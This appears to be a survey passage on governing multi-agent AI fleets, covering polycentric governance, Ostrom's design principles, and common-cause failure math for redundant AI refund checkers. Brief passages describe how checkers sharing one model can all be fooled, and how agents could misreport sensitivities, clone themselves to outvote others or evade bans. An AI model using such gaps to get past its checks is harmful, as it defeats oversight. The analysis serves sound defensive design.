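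This gain seems to come mostly from the records and duties, and less from the lack of a controller. Removing the first agent's explicit duties lowered the score from 72.8 to 60.4, and removing the second agent's lowered it to 50.4. Both are below AgentVerse's 66.5. A centralized fleet could presumably keep such records too. In about a third of the runs Nguyen and colleagues analyzed, the agents arranged themselves around a hub anyway. Because each agent sees only its own commitments, two refund agents with no commitment between them could still refund the same lamp twice.

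The Ripple Effect Protocol addresses the problem of agents that keep reacting to each other without settling. Each agent sends its decision along with a "sensitivity", which describes how that decision would change if conditions changed. For example, a shop's agent might order 120 units and add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%. Each agent combines its neighbors' sensitivities into a signal g and uses it to update a target θ, such as a stock level, by the rule θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The target then guides the agent's next decision. If the group needs a single answer, it takes the median of the targets.

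Chopra and colleagues tested the protocol against ordinary messages, in which agents shared their decisions and reasons. One test was the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which a small change in demand tends to cause larger swings in orders further up the chain. After customer demand doubled, agents using ordinary messages over- and under-ordered for more than ten rounds, at a total cost of $7,300. With the protocol, orders settled within three or four rounds and the total cost was $4,251. In another test, 20 agents had to agree on a time and price for a movie. Between 70% and 75% of them reached agreement when using the protocol, compared with at most 35% without it. Ordinary messages never produced agreement in groups larger than 20, while the protocol still worked with 200 agents.

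All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and stronger models might need less help. The tests also concern quantities and preferences that agents can adjust step by step, so they do not show that the protocol stops two agents from handing a task back and forth, which commitments address more directly. The protocol does not remove delay either, since agents in the 200-agent runs spent 59% of the time waiting. It also assumes every agent is honest. An agent that exaggerated its sensitivity could shift its neighbors' targets, and Chopra and colleagues leave defenses against this to future work.

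## The case for several overlapping authorities

A retailer, a courier and a payment company can all have a legitimate say in the refund for a broken lamp. The retailer decides what it owes the customer, the courier decides whether to accept blame for the damage, and the payment company can hold a transfer that looks fraudulent. None of them would accept another's orchestrator, and direct talks between the agents don't settle which company's rules apply. Scholars of government call an arrangement polycentric if it has several overlapping authorities that are each free to decide within their own scope and take account of one another. They have argued since the 1960s that such arrangements can work better than a single authority, and some researchers now want to govern AI agents this way.

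### A theory about cities

The idea comes from a dispute over American local government. Metropolitan areas had many cities, counties and special districts with overlapping territories, and reformers wanted to merge them into one large government. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this government "Gargantua" and doubted that it would do better, because no single size of government suits every public service. Pasadena couldn't control its smog alone, since the polluted air covered much of southern California. But a city of three million might be the wrong body to plan a neighborhood playground. Gargantua would suit harbors and mass transit, but residents might wait two or three years for it to improve a sidewalk.

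A small city also didn't have to produce every service itself. After Lakewood became a city in 1954, Los Angeles County expanded its system of selling services to newly formed cities. For example, a city could buy a police car on continuous patrol, with the necessary support, at a set price. It could also run a service itself or, for some services, hire a private firm or a neighboring city. The county could therefore work on a large scale while each city decided what to buy.

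Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, set three conditions for a polycentric system to be efficient. Each unit's size must match the reach of the service it provides, the units must cooperate where joint work benefits them, and they must have a way to resolve conflicts. Ostrom and colleagues did not claim that many governments always work better than one. He also conceded that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules under which the units act. Some critics had dismissed the article as a simple market model, but he replied that an ordinary market would fail to supply public services.

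### How it differs from hierarchy and independence

Under a single authority, one office has the final say over setting and enforcing rules. In a polycentric system, several offices each have limited powers to do this, and none can take over all of those powers. Delegation doesn't make a system polycentric. Cursor's lower planners make many decisions, but their authority comes from the root planner. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, would not count even a federal state as fully polycentric if all its units nested neatly under one national authority.

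A polycentric system needs authorities that adjust to one another, so ten retailers that run separate fleets and never deal with each other do not form one, even though they have ten centers of authority. McGinnis calls a system "proto-polycentric" if its authorities overlap and adjust to one another, and leaves it to researchers to check whether the results are good.

| Arrangement | Who has the final say | A disputed refund |
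|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | One authority, which can take back any power it delegates | The top controller decides |
| Independence | Each organization, for its own agents | Each organization decides alone, and contradictions remain |
| Polycentric | Several authorities, each within its own scope and under some common rules | The retailer and courier apply their own rules, and an arbitrator both accept settles what is left |

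Polycentric governance also differs from distributed control. The theory is about how authorities deal with one another, so each authority can run a strictly centralized fleet. A retailer, for example, could keep its orchestrator and still take part.

### What the police studies found

In the 1960s and 1970s, several national commissions wanted to merge America's small police departments, and one recommended abolishing all those with fewer than ten full-time officers. Elinor Ostrom objected in *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform* that the reformers had hardly any evidence. A national task force had supported its case with lists of how many officers each department employed, which don't measure how well the officers did their jobs.

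Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University, later known as the Bloomington school, compared similar neighborhoods that had police departments of different sizes. In *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, Ostrom and Whitaker studied five Black neighborhoods in the Chicago area. The Chicago police served some of them, while two suburbs, Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, had their own departments. Phoenix had seven full-time and 13 part-time officers, and East Chicago Heights had five full-time and four part-time. These two departments performed at least as well as Chicago's, even though Chicago spent 14 times as much per resident on policing the comparable neighborhoods.

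The researchers measured police performance in several ways, including residents' views of their safety and of their relations with the police. Among 29 agencies around St. Louis, they found no sign that departments that gave recruits more training performed better. In Nashville, where a metropolitan force covered the whole county, 15% of the residents interviewed in one neighborhood thought that the police of Berry Hill, a small town next door, were at least partly responsible for their area. Berry Hill's police had no official responsibility there, but researchers who rode along with them saw them patrol the neighborhood and sometimes answer the larger force's calls. The larger force took all its patrols off the street for roll call three times a day, so the overlap, which reformers considered wasteful, gave these residents a backup.

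A later study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two police departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments got more out of their resources in areas with many departments than in areas with few. However, radio communication and crime laboratories worked better with a small number of providers. These findings favor having many authorities run patrols but share support services.

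Elinor Ostrom later wrote that the researchers had found no case in which a large centralized police department outperformed smaller ones in similar neighborhoods. This record is strong, but the studies compared existing departments rather than running experiments. Residents of a suburb with its own police may differ from city residents in ways the researchers didn't measure, and people may judge officers more kindly when they know them.

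The findings also proved hard to turn into national policy. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which the Bloomington studies had supported, was generally ineffective after many departments adopted it, and attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local agencies. An earlier version of this problem shows that a formally independent authority may still have to follow its funders. When the police chiefs of Phoenix and East Chicago Heights asked for outside money, the only substantial grants open to them were for planning a merger with their neighbors.

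### The design principles

Elinor Ostrom went on to study common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater. It is hard to keep people from using such a resource, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. Many economists expected users to ruin these resources unless a government or a private owner took charge. Her team screened more than 500 case studies and coded 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems in detail. Of 25 farmer-managed irrigation systems, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-managed ones. But 11 of the fishing groups had no organization, so users don't always manage to govern themselves.

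She first looked for specific rules that led to success. The cases contained 27 kinds of rules about who could join and 112 about who could harvest what, and none was reliably linked to success. In 1990 she instead published eight broader "design principles" that long-lived systems tended to share. Suppose the agents of ten retailers all use a public parcel-tracking database that slows down when it gets too many requests. The principles might apply as follows.

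| Principle | What it requires | In the shared database |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | A list of retailers with access |
| Fit with local conditions | Rules suit the place, and costs match benefits | Tighter limits in December, and higher fees for heavy users |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Retailers vote on the limits |
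| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to users, and check both use and the resource | Auditors check request logs and response times |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start low and rise with repeated violations | A warning, then slower access, then a ban |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | An arbitrator who rules the same day |
| Recognized rights | The government accepts the users' right to make rules | A regulator lets the retailers set the limits |
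| Nested levels | Smaller bodies operate within larger ones where the resource requires it | Each retailer governs its fleet, and the group governs the database |

In 2009, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 later studies. Two-thirds confirmed that lasting systems had most of the principles and failed ones did not. The reviewers also found that three principles were worded too generally and split each in two. Elinor Ostrom said that some researchers whose studies disagreed had read the principles too rigidly. She may be right, but principles that allow a flexible reading are also harder to prove wrong. The review cannot show which principles a new system could do without.

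Laboratory experiments isolated some of the causes. Eight people each divided a number of tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource. A person with e tokens who put x of them into the resource earned

w(e − x) + (x/X)F(X),

where w is the safe return per token, X is everyone's total investment in the resource and F(X) is what the resource yields. Each extra token gets its owner a larger share of the yield but lowers the return on everyone else's tokens. Purely selfish players would invest 64 tokens in total, though the group would earn considerably more with only 36. Players who could not communicate invested even more than 64. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, summarize the results: groups reached 37% efficiency without communication, and between 97% and 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own sanctions.

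### When overlapping authorities work

Users can compare authorities only if they can see how well each one performs. Under the Los Angeles contract system, the county could have used money meant for welfare to undercut rival providers. A grand jury that examined the county's accounts helped prevent this.

Dissatisfied users must also be able to leave in practice. McGinnis reports that later scholars made easy entry, exit and switching central to the theory, because people can then correct an authority's mistakes by moving to another one. Companies that run agents may find it harder to leave, because Marshall's survey found that replacing a model takes a long time. Ten retailers with several suppliers to choose from may therefore still depend on the one they started with.

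Southern California's water supply shows why a system needs both conflict resolution and nested levels of authority. When cities pumped from the same underground basins, state courts settled their disputes. But the courts could only divide the existing water, so a group of cities formed a larger district to bring in more from the Colorado River. Larger bodies are also needed when harm crosses boundaries. A town that makes its factories cut pollution bears the cost while its neighbors share the benefit, so each town has a reason to wait for the others. A retailer that slows its own agents in the parcel database faces the same problem.

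### Criticisms and replies

McGinnis favors polycentric governance but considers coordination its critical weakness. His example is American health care, which private and public organizations built up program by program to meet the needs of particular groups. These programs duplicate effort in some areas and leave others uncovered. People who benefit from an existing program often resist a simpler system, even one that might eventually serve them better. Among AI agents, a forged receipt could spread through several fleets while the retailer, courier and payment company negotiated a common response.

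He replies that a system with many authorities also has many ways to correct itself. American environmental protection improved as some states passed stricter laws, nonprofit groups exposed polluters and companies began to compete for customers who cared about the environment. But some poorer states used weak rules to attract industry, and national regulations were needed to set a minimum. The example is better evidence for overlapping local and national authorities than for having no central authority.

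Overlapping authorities can also make it hard to tell whom to blame, and coordinating them takes time and money. McGinnis expects better services to make up for these drawbacks more often than people might think, but this is a hope based partly on the police studies, not a general finding. Ostrom and colleagues themselves noticed that local officials who wanted to keep higher authorities out of their disputes tended to negotiate in secret and withhold information about disagreements. Companies whose agents had jointly caused a loss could have the same motive.

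Some authorities are much stronger than others, and a strong one may exploit the rest instead of checking them. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct on its own and required neighboring areas to join the city to get its water. McGinnis adds that small, uniform groups usually organize more easily than large, scattered ones, so they can shift burdens onto people who can't defend themselves. He wants governments to make it easier for weak groups to organize, and he hopes that a party that dominates one area, such as the economy, will meet resistance from another, such as the courts. The annexations provoked enough opposition to block later water projects that lacked the other communities' consent, but by then the areas that had joined Los Angeles had lost their independence.

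### Proposals for AI agents

Ruan and Zhang apply these ideas to agents that have different owners and meet on the open internet. In their AgentCity system, agents propose rules and vote on them. They write the rules as smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a shared public record called a blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within these contracts. Humans judge violations, and every agent has a human owner who receives its rewards and penalties.

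Agents in AgentCity can set a task's budget, deadline and quality standards, but only humans can change the basic contracts, including the minimum deposit an agent must put up. "Clerk" agents register members, run debates and turn decisions into code, but cannot vote. AgentCity therefore divides power among agents, software and people under one constitution. This division is closer to the separation of powers in a single state than to several independent authorities, and all the participants depend on the same basic contracts.

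Ruan and Zhang argue that if each agent follows its owner's intentions, and most owners are reasonable, the whole group will behave acceptably. They preregistered an experiment to test this in a simulated economy where 50 to 1,000 agents share a limited pool of resources. By contrast, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that agents can each behave as intended and still cause collective harm when they share something finite, such as computing power, a public database or an open-source project. The ten retailers' agents could overload the parcel database even if each did exactly what its owner wanted. AgentCity makes owners pay for such harm, which works only if the rules recognize the harm and someone can trace it to an owner.

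Direct tests of Elinor Ostrom's ideas on language models are few and small. Ruan and Zhang cite a 2025 study in which Dante repeated her laboratory experiment with five AI agents. The agents reached 100% efficiency when they could make agreements and punish violations, but they failed with communication alone, which is enough to help human groups do better. In an earlier simulation by Piatti and colleagues (2024), even the best agents sustained a shared resource in fewer than 54% of cases. Those models are now well out of date, but the difference between communication and sanctions is worth testing again because many fleets rely on communication alone.

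*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) gives a mathematical account of why rules might matter inside companies that use agents. It treats the change in average performance as the sum of the effects of competition between groups and competition within them. Suppose a retailer keeps copying whichever refund agents save it the most money. Agents that reject valid claims will multiply inside the company, even as it loses customers to rivals. In Harré's framework, the design principles change the rewards so that what succeeds inside a group also helps the group. Graduated sanctions, for example, could make wrongful rejections cost more than they save.

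In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for governing institutions in OpenClaw, an open network of agents with no central orchestrator. The agents' social network had more than 770,000 registered members, about 12% of them active. Ruan checked public documents for 64 functions that a working society might need, such as settling disputes, and found at most 19% of them, with nothing coordinating those that were present. The checklist comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, because Ruan considers Ostrom's framework too focused on individual sets of rules to show what is missing overall. But a list of missing institutions, like the task force's list of small police departments, doesn't measure how well the existing arrangements perform.

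In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that people should run the several authorities. They propose local trials that humans document and audit. They warn against adding more automated controllers above the agents because they think each new layer leaves less room for human decisions. They acknowledge that agents act much faster than people can review, but they don't explain how human auditors would keep up.

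### How far the comparison with people goes

Vincent Ostrom's theory assumes decision makers who weigh costs and benefits and choose what serves their own interests. A fisher who helps ruin a fishery loses their livelihood, but a refund agent loses nothing when the parcel database fails, and a fine matters to it only if its instructions or training make it matter. The agent's owner does have something to lose, so the theory applies more naturally to the companies and regulators that govern fleets than to the agents themselves. AgentCity reflects this by directing penalties to human owners.

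Agents are also easy to copy. A village can count its fishers, but if each agent has a vote, a retailer can start 1,000 more in an afternoon and outvote everyone else. A banned agent can come back under a new name with a clean record, so graduated sanctions would never get past the first warning. Votes and penalties would have to apply to owners, not individual agents, and the system would have to stop one owner from posing as many.

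A shared model creates a different problem. Phoenix and Chicago had officers with different habits, so residents could compare the two. If a retailer, a courier and a payment company all use the same model to check receipts, one forged receipt may get past all three. The companies would still be separate authorities, but they would seldom have reason to disagree because their agents would usually reach the same result.

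Monitoring could be easier than in a fishery because software can log every action an agent takes, but no company sees all the logs. Ruan and Zhang measure visibility as the share of connections between services that a given person can inspect. If a job involves 5,000 connections among 1,000 services, and the retailer can see 3,000 of those connections, the share is 0.6. AgentCity raises the share to 1 by recording every connection publicly. This record shows which services relied on each other, but not what happened inside each service.

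## How to calculate failures that share a cause

Suppose the retailer, the courier and the payment company each run an agent that checks refunds, and each agent misses 5% of the bad ones. If their misses are unrelated, the probability that a bad refund gets past all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. Out of 100,000 bad refunds, 12 or 13 would go through.

Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if a miss by one checker doesn't change the odds of a miss by the others. The general rule is to multiply the chance that the first checker misses by the chance that the second misses when the first has, and then by the chance that the third misses when both have. If all three checkers run on the same model, the second and third chances may be far higher than 5%. Nuclear and chemical engineers have the same problem with backup valves and sensors, and have developed formulas for the part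 of the risk that the backups share.

### The beta-factor model

The most common formula is the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. It divides a component's failures into two kinds. A share β comes from causes that hit all copies of the component together, and the remaining 1 − β hits each copy separately. If p is the chance that one component fails, then

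p = βp + (1 − β)p.

All n copies can fail together in two ways. The shared cause can occur, which has a probability of βp, or every copy can happen to fail for its own reasons, which has a probability of about [(1 − β)p]ⁿ. Adding these gives

P(all n fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ.

If β is 0.1 for the three refund checkers, the first term is 0.5% and the second is about 0.009%. They add up to about 0.51%, so about 509 of the 100,000 bad refunds would go through instead of 12 or 13.

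| Checkers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

The first term doesn't contain n, so adding checkers can't push the result below 0.5%. A fourth checker would stop only about nine more bad refunds in 100,000. Halving either β or each checker's miss rate would stop about 250.

Rausand and Lundteigen divide a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several components to that root cause. In the refund example, the root cause might be that a model overlooks altered dates, and the coupling factor is that all three companies use this model. A better model would reduce both separate and shared misses, while switching two of the companies to other models would only weaken the coupling.

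Checkers can also fail together because they rely on the same data. If the courier's database wrongly lists a parcel as lost, three checkers on three different models may all approve the refund. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) treats the checker's model and its source of evidence as separate things to vary. It cites a proof by Bara that a program that receives only the checkers' reports cannot distinguish independent confirmations from repeats of a single piece of evidence.

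An agent and its checker can also fail from the same cause. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates the fraction of errors caught by multiplying the fraction the checker normally catches by the probability that it does not share the cause of the error. A checker that normally catches 95% of errors catches only 85.5% if it has a 10% chance of sharing the cause.

### How engineers estimate β

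Engineers get β from expert judgment, checklists or records of past failures. With a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, they grade eight features of a system, such as staff training and the separation between components, from "a" (worst) to "e" (best). Each grade is worth a number of points, and β is the total divided by 50,000. Operating procedures carry the most weight. β ranges from 0.001 for a system with the best grade on every feature to 0.30 for one with the worst.

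IEC 61508, an international safety standard, estimates β using 37 yes-or-no questions. The estimates range from 0.5% to 5% for the computers that decide whether to shut equipment down, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and parts such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous, that the standard doesn't explain its scores, and that improving the answer to one or a few questions doesn't change β.

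These ranges describe industrial equipment. Three copies of one language model could easily have a much higher β, because they share much of what makes them miss a forgery.

The nuclear industry has more data. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' failure reports for common-cause events and enter them in a database for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Analysts use the database to estimate the shared part, but they first have to decide which components belong in a group. NRC staff have warned that uncertainty about this grouping can lead analysts to overestimate the risk.

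The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every copy. This is reasonable for two valves but not for 1,000 agents, since a confusing instruction might mislead only 300 of them. The alpha-factor model instead estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together, which takes more data. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment* describes it as one of the most widely adopted models. Neither model is meant for error propagation, which Smith and Watson's 1980 definition of common-cause failure excludes.

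*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta-factor split to AI agents. Three agents on different models read saved web pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed the hazard codes for nine substances, and a majority vote combined their lists. On substances with several codes, the best agent failed in none of its 70 runs, the middle one in 7 of 69, and the worst in 30 of 70, while the majority vote failed in 1 of 70.

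Across the whole mix of substances, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated the vote's failure rate at 1.2% to 5.0% and the best agent's at 0.05% to 3.6%. The vote protected against picking a bad model but did not clearly beat the best one. The test was small, and all the middle agent's failures came from a single substance.

The step that combines the answers can also fail, which puts another lower limit on the system's chance of failure. If v is the chance that this step fails and Φ is the chance that at least two agents fail, the formula gives the system's chance of failure as v + (1 − v)Φ. With a v of 5%, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle agent.

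Tunctürk and colleagues tried values for the shared part from none to the maximum instead of measuring it. Even the maximum raised their highest estimate for the vote only from 6.2% to 7.2%. They defined the shared part as a fraction of the best agent's failures, which were rare. This definition leaves out any flaw that only the two weaker agents share, even though such a flaw could decide a majority vote.

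### Good and bad rounds in a fleet

Three checkers examine the same refund, but the 1,000 agents in the refund fleet each handle a different claim, so the retailer wants to know how many agents are wrong in the same round. Let n be the number of agents, p the chance that a given agent is wrong, and ρ the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both agents are always right or wrong together. The average number of errors per round is np, or 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, whatever the value of ρ.

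The variance measures how far rounds stray from this average. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to it, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents contributes ρp(1 − p). The sum is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. If ρ is 0, the variance is 19.6 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so almost every round has between 7 and 33 errors. If ρ is 0.1, the term in brackets rises from 1 to 100.9 and the standard deviation rises to 44.5. A correlation of only 0.1 has this large an effect because each agent is correlated with 999 others.

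Enlarging the fleet barely reduces this variation when failures are correlated. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation would be only 0.14% of the fleet if failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 4.4%, the same as with 1,000 agents.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes one way to interpret ρ when many agents run on one model. With probability ρ, all of them copy a single outcome, and otherwise each succeeds or fails independently. If ρ is 0.1, about 90% of rounds have around 20 scattered errors. In the other 10% of rounds, the agents all succeed 98% of the time and all fail 2% of the time. The retailer would therefore see all 1,000 decisions go wrong about once in 500 rounds.

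A second fleet could have the same average and standard deviation but make about 118 errors in roughly one round in six and none in the rest. If the retailer can tolerate 100 wrong refunds in a round, this fleet exceeds the limit about once in six rounds, and the first only once in 500. The formula gives the standard deviation but not the distribution of errors, so the retailer should also record how many errors occur in each round.

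### Programs written separately

In the 1970s and 1980s, some software engineers hoped to avoid shared failures through N-version programming, in which several teams would write the same program without contacting each other. The versions would run side by side, and a majority vote would decide the output. Supporters trusted the vote so much that one suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

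Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

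Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically equivalent but can give a different result at a computer's limited precision. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attributed these faults to gaps in the students' mathematics, not to the specification. About half of the faults they found occurred in at least two programs, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of these shared faults.

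Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done. The original paper had warned that the result might not extend to other programs and didn't show N-version programming to be useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three versions with a majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

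*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 candidates, of which 48 passed the entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent, so using different companies' models and different languages had not removed the shared mistakes.

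Voting helped here too. In the million tests, a single version failed 387 times on average, and a group of three failed 131 times. About two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But multiplying the failure rates, as if the versions failed independently, would give an average of less than one failure per group. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The retailer may therefore need to fix the refund fleet's instructions before it pays for a second model.

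### Why separate work still fails together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs tend to fail together if some inputs are harder than others, even when the programmers don't communicate or make any particular mistake in common.

They define the difficulty θ(x) of an input x as the share of all possible programmers whose program would get it wrong. For a given input, two programs by randomly chosen programmers fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next, so the overall chance is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

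P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate. Variance is never negative. Joint failures are therefore at least as common as independence predicts, and exactly as common only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of bad refunds are so crude that no checker misses them, and the other 10% are clever forgeries that each checker misses half the time. A single checker misses 5% of bad refunds overall. Two checkers both miss 2.5%, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. Three checkers all miss 1.25%, a hundred times the 0.0125% expected if their misses were independent. The rates are higher because any refund the first checker misses must be a clever forgery, so the second checker has a 50% chance of missing it, rather than 5%.

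The same variance also determines the correlation in the fleet formula, since ρ = Var(θ)/[p(1 − p)]. For these forgeries, ρ is 0.47. The agents in a fleet handle different claims, so their correlation depends on how much the difficulty varies between rounds, for example when a new type of forgery starts to circulate.

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs can greatly increase the number of program versions a majority vote needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on average once in 5,000 inputs. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer who assumed that versions fail independently would use five versions, but 17 would be needed.

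More than half of all programmers get certain inputs wrong, and on those inputs a majority vote is more likely to be wrong when it includes more versions. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which seven versions worked best and adding more made the system worse. Each checker misses the clever forgeries exactly half the time, so a majority vote misses 5% of bad refunds however many checkers take part.

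If any one checker can block a payment, four checkers would instead miss 0.6% of bad refunds, and each additional one would halve that. The beta-factor model would give a minimum miss rate that more checkers could not reduce, because in that model the shared cause defeats every checker. The retailer therefore has to know whether its checkers are all unable to detect a forgery or merely bad at detecting one. Under this rule, each new checker will also reject some honest claims.

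### Choosing versions that differ

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to versions that developers deliberately build in different ways. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, and the formula becomes

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. When it is negative, diverse versions can, in theory, fail together less often than independent ones. Suppose 10% of bad refunds are hard for each of two checkers, and each checker misses half of the ones that are hard for it. How often both miss the same refund depends on how many refunds are hard for both.

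| Bad refunds that are hard for both | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (identical weaknesses) | 2.5% |
| 5% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 0.25%, as if independent |
| None | 0% |

Littlewood and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect some benefit from different methods, but they see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. When Littlewood and Miller applied their formula to data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, the correlation was positive.

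Diversity can also increase failures if the second method is much worse. If the second checker misses 60% of the forgeries that are hard for the first, the pair misses 3% of bad refunds. Two checkers of the first type would miss only 2.5%, even though their weaknesses are identical. Diversity can create organizational problems too. Airbus used separately written software in several of its airliners, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch errors in the requirements.

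The benefit also depends on how the system combines the answers. Littlewood and Miller found that if one correct version is enough and the methods are equally good, it is best to spread the versions evenly across the methods. For example, five checkers should be split two, two and one across three models. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for a majority vote among three versions.

A majority vote among diverse checkers can do worse than a single checker. Suppose there are three kinds of forgery, each making up 2.5% of bad refunds, and each checker recognizes only one kind, different from the others. Each checker alone misses 5% of bad refunds. But any given forgery gets past two of the three checkers, so the majority approves them all and 7.5% of bad refunds go through. If one objection were enough to stop a payment, no bad refunds would go through.

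These models explain why failures coincide, but they don't give the variance or covariance for a particular system. Littlewood and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to test the combined system. To show with 99% confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 runs, they need about 46,000 tests without a failure. Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at that level.

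A retailer could run 46,000 test refunds, since a fleet of 1,000 agents handles that many claims in 46 rounds. But the tests would have to resemble the forgeries that criminals send, and criminals who find a kind of receipt that gets past all three checkers will send more of that kind.

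## What power grids and industrial control show

Few companies have run a large fleet of agents for long, so there is little record of how such fleets fail, but power grid failures have been documented for decades. A grid combines central control rooms with thousands of devices that act on their own. After a big blackout, official investigators reconstruct what each part did, sometimes to the millisecond. They have found cases where control room operators lost track of the grid's condition, and cases where separate devices all shut down at once because they followed the same rule.

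### How a grid divides control

Electricity is hard to store in large quantities, so generators must produce it at the moment customers use it. A mismatch changes the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on a 2003 power failure.

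When a large power plant breaks down, the grid's frequency starts to fall. Within seconds, the other generators raise their output without waiting for instructions. Under a common setting, a generator would add its full capacity if the frequency fell by 5%, or 3 hertz on a 60-hertz grid. It therefore adds 3.3% of its capacity when the frequency drops by 0.1 hertz.

This response stops the fall in frequency but can't reverse it. If the frequency went back to 60 hertz, the same rule would make the generators withdraw the extra power, and the shortage would return. The frequency therefore settles a little below normal until the area's control center brings in reserves, which takes several minutes. A central program called automatic generation control handles much of this process.

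Operators plan further ahead, scheduling generation, typically by the hour, and trying to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one important line or generator. Protective relays act separately. Each relay measures current and voltage at its own location and disconnects equipment when they cross a preset limit.

| Layer | Typical speed | What it does | Where the decision happens |
|---|---|---|---|
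| Protective relays | Under a tenth of a second | Disconnect a faulty line or machine | At each relay |
| Generator response | Seconds | Stops a fall or rise in frequency | At each generator |
| Automatic generation control | Minutes | Returns the frequency to normal | In the control center's computer |
| Operators | Minutes to days | Schedule generation and keep reserves | In the control room |

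If the frequency still falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid, a step engineers call load shedding.

Generators can coordinate without messages because each one can measure a power shortage from the drop in frequency, which is nearly the same across the whole grid. Restoring the frequency requires deciding which plants should supply the extra power, and a central program makes that decision.

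### Why plants keep safety apart from control

Refineries and chemical plants go further and keep two separate systems. A control system that fills a fuel tank reads a level gauge and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. If the gauge sticks at 60%, the control system leaves the valve open, and any alarm that depends on the same gauge stays silent. Better programming wouldn't help much, because the program doesn't receive the true level.

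A safety system for this tank has its own sensor, small computer and valve. It does nothing in normal operation and cuts off the inflow if the level gets too high. IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industries, requires the safety system to be separate enough from the control system that a control failure can't compromise the protection. A small system that does only one thing is also easier to test, and engineers can improve the control program without changing the safety system.

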